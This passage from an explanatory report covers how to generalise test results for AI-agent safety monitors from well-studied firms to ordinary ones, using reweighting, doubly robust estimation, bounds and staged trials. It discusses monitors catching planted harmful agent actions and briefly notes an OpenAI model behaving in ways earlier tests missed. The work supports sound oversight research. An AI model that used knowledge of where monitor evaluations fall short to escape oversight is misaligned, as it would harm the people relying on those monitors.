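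The second condition fails completely if the evaluators tested ten well-studied deployments and no ordinary ones. All ten sites then represent the same kind of deployment and get the same weight, so the corrected average stays at 90%. Distinguishing more finely among the ten would not help much, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the results it averages. If catch rates at the ten sites ran from 82% to 97%, no set of positive weights could produce 66%.

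Software may not reveal that a kind of firm is missing from the study, because a regression can still assign it a small but positive selection probability p, and the analysis will still produce an estimate. *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (2021) recommends plotting the estimated selection probabilities to look for gaps. This check is harder with more characteristics, since almost every site is then unique in some way.

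### Measuring how similar the sites are

A similarity index can warn an analyst that reweighting will work badly. Tipton (2014), in *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?*, proposed one that groups sites by their estimated chance of selection and compares the share of the population in each group j, wₚ(j), with the share of the study sites there, wₛ(j):

index = Σ √[wₚ(j) × wₛ(j)]

The index is 1 if the shares match exactly and 0 if the study and the population have no group in common. In Tipton's scheme, a sample that scores above 0.90 is as similar to the population as a random sample of the same size. A sample that scores between 0.50 and 0.90 needs reweighting, and one that scores below 0.50 is too different from the population to generalize from.

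The 100 deployments have only two groups, so the index is easy to calculate for different sets of ten study sites:

| Ten study sites | Index | Error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Two well-studied, eight ordinary | 1.00 | None |
| Five of each | 0.95 | 9 points too high |
| Eight well-studied, two ordinary | 0.80 | 18 points too high |
| All well-studied | 0.45 | 24 points too high |

The index correctly flags the last sample as unusable, but the sample with five of each kind passes comfortably even though its plain average is 9 points too high. This happens because the index compares the characteristics of sites without measuring how strongly results depend on them. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a generalization, but a high score is weak evidence that the plain average is right. The score also doesn't account for characteristics that the analyst left out.

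Tipton and colleagues have applied the index to randomized trials in American schools. According to a research brief from Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, Florida, California and Texas were over-represented, and 46% of states had no schools in any of the reviewed studies. The missing states may not matter much, since Tipton points out that geography by itself probably explains little of the variation in effects. For the same reason, wide geographic coverage doesn't make a sample representative, and a vendor that advertises tests in ten countries may have tested only large software firms.

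Healthcare Economist's *Increasing generalizability of RCTs* (2014) describes an index that Gheorghe and colleagues proposed for measuring how representative a medical trial's sites are. The index uses site characteristics that could affect a treatment's cost-effectiveness.

### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of reweighting, an analyst can build a model that predicts the result at every site in the target population and average the predictions. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods:

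estimate = average prediction in the target population + weighted average of (actual result − predicted result) at the study sites

The second term uses the study sites to correct the predictions. With enough data, the estimate will be right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

The table applies this to the 100 deployments. The model always predicts 90% for the well-studied sites, which is correct. For the ordinary sites, it predicts either 60%, which is correct, or 70%, which is too high.

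| Prediction for ordinary sites | Study sites and weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Eight and two, wrongly given equal weight | 66% | 0 | 66% |
| 70% | Eight and two, correct weights | 74% | −8 | 66% |
| 70% | Eight and two, wrongly given equal weight | 74% | −2 | 72% |
| 70% | Ten well-studied, no ordinary | 74% | 0 | 74% |

In the last row, the model predicts every study site perfectly, so its error on ordinary sites does not show up in the data. A doubly robust estimator does not protect against bias from a kind of site that is missing from the study.

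*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to correct for unrepresentative human raters. Developers often pay online workers to judge whether an AI system's answers are helpful or harmful. These workers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, and some decline to rate disturbing material. Guerdan and colleagues therefore asked a language model to rate each answer as if it were a person of a given age, race and so on. They used these ratings to help predict what human raters would say, rather than relying on them alone.

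They tested the method on three datasets while varying how unrepresentative the raters and conversations were, how many ratings were missing, and how good the language model's ratings were. The first dataset was entirely artificial. The second used 1,000 real conversations from the PRISM collection, with ratings by GPT-5 in place of human ones. The third used 300 conversations from the DICES collection, with real human ratings of harmfulness. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average, which should happen 95% of the time.

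| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the available human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Predictions alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The doubly robust method was clearly the best, although its intervals were still too narrow on DICES. It also had the smallest average error on all three datasets. The version in the table estimates each weight directly. A more traditional version calculates each weight by dividing one estimated quantity by another, and its intervals contained the true value only 32% of the time on DICES.

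Reweighting alone did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. On PRISM, where ratings ran from 1 to 100, its average error was about 25 points, compared with 1.3 for the plain average. Guerdan and colleagues note that weights become unstable when some chances of selection are tiny, which is common when the characteristics include the content of a text. Their reweighting formula also doesn't make the weights average 1, which may have added to the error. If the weights averaged 0.7, for example, a typical rating of 70 would become 49. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* describes a version that rescales the weights to prevent this.

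Unrepresentative sites are harder to correct for than unrepresentative raters. Guerdan and colleagues had hundreds of conversations, many rated by several people, whereas an evaluator of an AI monitor might have ten sites, far too few to fit both models well. They could also ask a language model to imitate any rater they described, but nobody has shown that a model can predict how a particular firm's staff will respond to alerts. A site's staff, tools and permissions also help determine the outcome itself, whereas a rater only judges an existing answer.

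The method also assumes that a given kind of person would rate a given answer the same way in both populations. The equivalent assumption for sites is that the monitor would get the same average result at two firms with the same recorded characteristics. This is the same as the first condition for reweighting, and it is harder to believe when the only recorded characteristics are a firm's size and industry.

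### Bounds when no ordinary site was tested

If evaluators have no results from ordinary sites, they can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose they know only that the 20 well-studied deployments catch 90% of serious failures. The other 80 could catch anything from none to all of them:

lowest possible average = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 0 = 18%

highest possible average = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 100 = 98%

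A range from 18% to 98% is nearly useless for making a decision, but it is all we can conclude about the whole population from the test alone. Testing the same 20 deployments for longer would not narrow it.

An analyst can also work backwards from a decision. If an insurer requires an average of at least 75%, the catch rate r at ordinary sites must satisfy

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × r ≥ 75, so r ≥ 71.25%

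The insurer can now ask whether ordinary operators are likely to catch at least 71% of serious failures. Someone who has worked with small firms may have a useful opinion, and a modest test could settle the question.

Assumptions about the ordinary sites narrow the range. It may be reasonable to assume that ordinary sites do no better on average than well-studied ones, which would lower the top of the range to 90%. If incident records show that ordinary operators catch 30% of failures unaided, and the monitor doesn't reduce that rate, the bottom rises to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

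The assumption that the monitor does no harm needs some defence, because staff might rely on it and stop looking for problems themselves. Allowing for a loss of up to 10 points at ordinary sites would lower the bottom of the range to 34%. The range includes 75% with or without this allowance, so the insurer can't yet decide. If a small test then showed that ordinary sites catch between 50% and 70%, the population average would be between 58% and 74%, and the insurer could conclude that its requirement isn't met.

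The same method works for the monitor's effect. The gain at the well-studied sites is 10 points. If ordinary operators catch 30% unaided, their gain could be anywhere from −30 to 70 points, and the average gain across all 100 deployments lies between −22 and 58. Assuming that the monitor does no harm raises the lower limit of that average to 2 points.

### Predicting the result at one more site

A firm thinking of buying a monitor cares less about the average across all firms than about its own result. A random-effects model describes the difference by splitting the result measured at each site into three parts:

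result at site s = overall mean + b(s) + e(s)

Here b(s) is how far the site truly differs from the mean, and e(s) is measurement error. If SD is the standard deviation of b(s) between sites, SE is the standard error of the estimated mean, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of sites, then

confidence interval for the mean = estimated mean ± t × SE

prediction interval for a new site = estimated mean ± t × √(SD² + SE²)

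The prediction interval is wider because a new site will differ from the mean even if the evaluator knows the mean exactly. Suppose evaluators test a random sample of ordinary sites, measure each site's catch rate exactly, and find a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Sites tested | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 71% | 24% to 96% |
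| 100 | 57% to 63% | 30% to 90% |

Testing 90 more sites makes the confidence interval much narrower but barely changes the prediction interval. These intervals assume that results follow a bell curve and that the new site comes from the same population as the tested ones. A prediction interval based on well-studied sites therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary site.

Evaluators can check such predictions by leave-one-site-out testing. They set aside one site, predict its result from the others, compare the prediction with the actual result, and repeat this for every site. The errors show how well the method predicts results at sites like those in the data.

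Errors in predicting held-out sites can be misleadingly small when all the sites are well studied. Suppose evaluators predict the catch rate at each of ten well-studied sites from the other nine. If the rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error will be about 5 points. But if ordinary sites average 60%, the same method will overestimate their catch rates by about 30 points on average. The test can't reveal this because the data include no ordinary site to hold out.

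Leaving out a whole kind of site at a time is a more demanding test. An evaluator with eight well-studied sites and two ordinary ones could set aside both ordinary sites, predict 90% for them from the other eight, and find an error of about 30 points. That would show that extrapolating to a new kind of site is risky, although the error for another missing kind could be larger or smaller.

### How much evidence does extrapolation need?

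The fertility study by Dehejia and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is a rare chance to see how predictions improve as more sites are added. The study used 142 samples from 61 countries, each covering one country in one year. On average, having two boys or two girls made a mother about 4 percentage points more likely to have a third child.

Predictions from one sample to another were right on average when the two were similar in characteristics such as education and income, but became poor quite quickly as the samples diverged. A difference of one standard deviation in mothers' education was associated with an error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the average effect. Geographic distance did not reliably predict the error for this outcome.

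Dehejia and colleagues then predicted each year's results using only earlier years, to imitate a researcher limited to past evidence. A model that picked the most similar earlier sample did better than an average of all earlier samples, but its predictions did not become reliable until about 1985, when 54 samples had accumulated. From then on, its average error each year stayed between about −3 and 2 percentage points.

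They also used leave-one-out errors to calculate prediction intervals, which almost always contained the effect later measured. Under their decision rule, a policymaker can rely on existing evidence if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold for action, and should otherwise run a new experiment. With a threshold of zero, a policymaker following the rule would still have run more experiments after more than 100 samples and about 10 million women. Sampling error was tiny by then, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from differences between countries and years that the recorded characteristics didn't explain. Better data on those differences would therefore have helped more than additional samples.

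The figure of about 50 samples is specific to this dataset. A monitor whose effect hardly varied between sites would need fewer sites. But Dehejia and colleagues had an easier problem in one important way, because having two daughters is much the same "treatment" everywhere, while two firms that buy the same monitor may set it up and respond to its alerts quite differently.

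## When is it reasonable to test at well-studied sites first?

An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about ordinary firms has to test some of them eventually, because no correction can make up for a kind of site that nobody tested. But there are good reasons to test at well-studied sites first.

### The case for starting there

A monitor that can block an agent's actions can itself do damage, for example by stopping a payroll run halfway. An experienced security team will probably notice within minutes and switch the monitor off, but a firm where the alerts go to the office manager may not discover the problem until payday.

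Good records matter just as much, because an evaluator can't work out what share of failures a monitor catches without knowing how many it missed. Six alerts in a month could mean the monitor caught six of seven failures or six of sixty. An evaluator can tell which only at a site with full logs and people who investigate them.

Some sites are also better able to give meaningful consent. A large firm's lawyers and engineers can work out which customer messages and source code the monitor will read, negotiate the terms, and withdraw if the trial goes badly. A small firm that ticks a box during installation may not know what it has agreed to.

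A sound measurement at an unusual site can be more useful than a poor one at a typical site. In Allcott's energy data, randomized trials at other utilities were a better guide than cheaper studies at more typical sites, so the data don't support replacing such trials to "sacrifice internal validity for external validity." Site selection bias is therefore a reason to run some randomized trials in less convenient places, but not to give them up. Allcott also accepts that choosing sites at random is costly and not always worthwhile. When an organisation can expand only slowly, or doesn't yet know whether a programme works, starting with the people most likely to respond gets the most from its money.

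The safety argument depends on a site having experienced people, the measurement argument on it having records, and the consent argument on it understanding what it is agreeing to. An evaluator can sometimes supply what a less-studied site lacks. For example, an engineer who can switch the monitor off could stand by at an inexperienced firm while the firm's own staff handle the alerts. That would make it reasonable to test at such a firm much earlier.

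The main danger is that nobody tests the method again, and it spreads on the basis of the first test alone, as the neck operation did.

### Can it work, and does it work?

Medical researchers distinguish efficacy trials, which test whether a treatment can work under good conditions, from effectiveness trials, which test whether it works in ordinary use. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, call the two approaches explanatory and pragmatic. They consider both legitimate and place most trials somewhere in between. They worry that researchers who want to inform everyday decisions often design explanatory trials by default.

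PRECIS-2 helps researchers notice this before a trial begins. They state the trial's purpose, score the design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) in nine domains, and change the design if the scores don't fit the purpose. The tool is for clinical trials, but it adapts easily to an AI monitor intended for businesses of all kinds:

| Domain | A design that would score near 1 | A design that would score near 5 |
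|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only coding agents with complete logs | Any agents that customers run |
| Recruitment | Personal invitations from the vendor | Firms that sign up in the usual way |
| Setting | Software firms with security teams | The full range of customers |
| Organisation | The vendor's engineers tune the monitor | The customer's usual staff install it |
| Flexibility of delivery | The trial fixes the alert settings | Each firm chooses its own settings |
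| Flexibility of adherence | Researchers remind staff to open alerts | Nobody reminds them |
| Follow-up | Researchers review every session | Researchers use ordinary incident records |
| Primary outcome | Number of alerts raised | Harm that customers care about |
| Primary analysis | Only firms that used the monitor properly | Every firm in the trial |

The scores depend on where people will use the results. Loudon and colleagues give the example of a trial in a country's most specialized intensive care units. That setting is pragmatic if the results are meant for those units, and explanatory if they are meant for all intensive care units. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is a pragmatic test for OpenAI and an explanatory one for a dental practice.

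Extra staff and training normally lower the score for organisation. Loudon and colleagues give the lowest score to a network of ten academic centres that used additional staff and equipment to test treatments for acute lung failure. Doctors later struggled to apply one of its results in ordinary care. The exception is help that the treatment can't work without, which researchers should describe as part of the treatment. For example, if a vendor's engineers spent a month tuning the monitor at each test site, the vendor tested the monitor and the tuning together. If customers receive only the software, the vendor hasn't tested the product they are buying.

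The nine scores are separate, so an evaluator can combine a pragmatic setting with explanatory follow-up. For example, researchers could test at ordinary firms, where the usual staff read the alerts, and review every session themselves. This would give much of the measurement quality of a well-studied site, as long as the reviewers don't tell staff what they missed.

Research on tools for responsible AI, such as software that checks a model for unfair treatment of some groups, shows how a field can neglect to test whether its tools work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on evaluations of 27 such tools. Most of the evaluations tested whether people could use the tool, often in small laboratory studies, rather than whether it changed how companies developed AI. Berman and colleagues collected the tools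 in late 2022 and chose them for variety, so their findings may not describe current practice or the field as a whole.

### Is failure at a good site more informative than success?

One argument for testing at well-studied sites first is that failure at a favourable site is strong evidence against a method, even though success there is only weak evidence for it. By this reasoning, a monitor that doesn't help expert engineers is unlikely to help anyone else.

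The argument holds if the site's advantages help the method, but it can fail if they leave the method little to do. The invented figures below show how a 50% belief that a monitor is worth having at ordinary firms changes after a trial at a firm with expert staff.

| | Skill makes the monitor more useful | Skill leaves little to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result if the monitor is worth having at ordinary firms | 95% | 30% |
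| Chance of a good result if it isn't | 60% | 10% |
| Belief after a good result | 61% | 75% |
| Belief after a poor result | 11% | 44% |

In the first case, a poor result nearly settles the question, while a good one barely changes the evaluator's mind. In the second, a good result is the informative one, because the experts were already catching most failures and a poor result was likely whether or not the method worked.

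In the example of the 100 invented deployments, this mistake could lead buyers to reject a useful monitor. Suppose they consider a monitor worthwhile only if it adds at least 15 points to the catch rate. This one adds 10 points at the well-studied sites and 30 at the ordinary sites, so buyers who saw results only from the well-studied sites would reject it. Something similar could have happened with the Reading First programme, because its effect would have looked smaller in the districts that researchers usually study.

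The argument is safer for how well staff perform with the monitor than for how much the monitor improves their performance, since skilled staff rarely make performance worse. If experts with the monitor catch only half of serious failures, ordinary staff will probably catch fewer. Even then, the evaluator should check that the failures were equally hard to spot, because a leading software firm may face cleverer attacks than a dental practice.

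Evaluators can make a small gain easier to interpret by also reporting the catch rate without the monitor. At the well-studied deployments, staff catch 80% of failures unaided and 90% with the monitor, so the monitor catches half of the failures they would otherwise miss. If it also caught half of the missed failures at the ordinary sites, where staff miss 70%, it would add 35 percentage points, which is much closer to the true gain of 30 than the 10 points measured at the well-studied deployments. The forecast would still be far too high if staff at the ordinary sites left most alerts unread.

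Whether success or failure is more informative also depends on how rare the failures are, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows for tests of AI models. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 independent prompts to test whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%. A test with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence of safety. Even a test with one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at 1%.

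If the question is instead whether the rate is 0.01% or 0.005%, a clean test provides almost no evidence, while one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. So for rare and severe failures, a single failure should count for far more than a clean record, even at a favourable site.

### Which site should come next?

A staged plan makes it harder for the first test to become the last. For a monitor, the stages might be:

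| Stage | Where | What the evaluator must learn before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only | One well-studied site | How many alerts are correct, and whether the monitor disrupts work |
| Alerts on in randomly chosen weeks | A few well-studied sites | Whether alerts raise the catch rate, and how much tuning and staff time this takes |
| First unlike sites | Two or three firms that lack an important advantage | Whether the gain survives without that advantage |
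| Lottery | A stratified sample of the target population | The average result, the spread between sites, and who refused |
| General release | All customers | Whether the results hold for new versions and new kinds of work |

The third stage needs the most thought, because ordinary firms differ from well-studied ones in many ways. A rough way to choose the next site is to consider each advantage that well-studied firms have, and multiply the share of the target population that lacks it by how much worse the monitor might do without it. Suppose 70% of customers have nobody on call to read alerts, which might lower the catch rate by 30 percentage points, and another 10% use agents with incomplete logs, which might lower it by 40. The first problem could reduce the population average by 21 points and the second by only 4, so a firm with nobody on call should come next. An evaluator who cares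 more about the worst sites than the average might choose a firm with incomplete logs instead.

A bad result at a new site is easier to explain if the site otherwise resembles the old ones. If the monitor does badly at a similar software firm that has no security staff, the missing staff are a plausible cause. If it does badly at a clinic with no security staff, incomplete logs and different agents, the result shows that the monitor can fail but gives little idea why. Testing at two or three firms of the same kind is better than testing at one, since any single firm may be unusual.

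A bad result at this stage doesn't have to end the project. The vendor might add a service that reads alerts at night, or sell only to firms that have someone to read them.

Testing at a few dissimilar sites is not a substitute for the lottery, however. The first ten energy trials covered varied places, but their results were still misleading. Allcott found that adjusting the forecast for recorded differences between sites was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. He suggests making an extra effort to recruit reluctant partners, much as survey researchers follow up with people who don't reply, because reluctant sites may differ in ways that nobody has recorded. In testing the monitor, that would mean going back to a few firms that refused and offering them better terms.

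Sales should follow the same stages. A vendor that has finished only the second stage can reasonably sell to firms with security teams, but should tell other firms that they would be among the first of their kind to use the product. The vendor may also have to repeat earlier stages when the agents change. For example, OpenAI's long-horizon model behaved in ways that tests on shorter tasks had not revealed.

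### What may an evaluator claim?

Testing at well-studied sites does readers no harm if they know the evaluator did so. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers should state which population, task, organisational setting and AI version a finding applies to, and what further evidence would extend it. They should also say where readers should not extrapolate the result, and the abstract should state whether the trial is a proof of concept or tests efficacy, effectiveness or implementation.

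The guidelines include a template for claims. It includes the people and their task, what they had access to, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the comparison, and the study period, and it ends with a statement that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what the study supports. The guidelines are for trials that randomly give people access to AI, so applying them to a monitor is an analogy. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

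The three conditions in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* provide a second check. The paper is about tests of models, but each condition has a counterpart for a monitor.

Having enough data means having enough independent data. Results from the same source tend to resemble one another, and the paper uses a standard formula to correct for this:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

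Here n is the number of results, m is the number from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Suppose evaluators plant 1,000 harmful actions and ρ is 0.1 within each firm. The results provide about as much information as 92 independent results if the actions are spread evenly over ten randomly chosen firms, but only as much as about 10 if they are all at one firm. If a vendor reports only the total number of actions, the two tests look equally strong.

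The second condition is that the test represents real use. A test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking test results to deployment. A monitor might catch every problem in 10,000 coding tasks and still miss most problems in payroll work. The paper found signs of such a gap when it compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

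Finally, success must generalize beyond the test cases. An evaluator can check this by planting kinds of failure that the monitor's developers have never seen.

Suppose a vendor advertises that "our monitor catches 90% of serious AI agent failures", on the strength of an invented trial at ten well-studied firms. A claim that the trial supports would be:

An eight-week efficacy trial tested version 2.1 of the monitor at ten software firms with full-time security teams. Staff using the monitor caught 90% of the serious failures that evaluators planted in the work of coding agents, compared with 80% in randomly chosen weeks without it, a gain of 10 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 14). The vendor had approached 40 firms, and the ten that agreed had all hosted research before. Nobody has tested later versions, or tested the monitor at firms without security staff or with other kinds of agent.

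An advertisement can't fit all of this, but it could say that the monitor raised the catch rate from 80% to 90% at ten software firms with security teams. That is accurate, and it lets the owner of a dental practice see that the trial didn't include businesses like hers.

### Do developers have to say how they chose their test settings?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) covers part of this question in its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must test models with methods that match the model's expected context of use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation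 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Before release, they must also submit a report on their risk analysis, safeguards and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A requirement to match the expected context of use covers how realistic a test is, but doesn't by itself oblige a developer to explain how it found its test sites or disclose which organisations refused. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, not to AI systems, so a company that only sells a monitor would probably fall outside it. Other parts of the code and other countries' laws may require more. A buyer can ask the vendor for a list of the organisations it approached and make it a condition of purchase.
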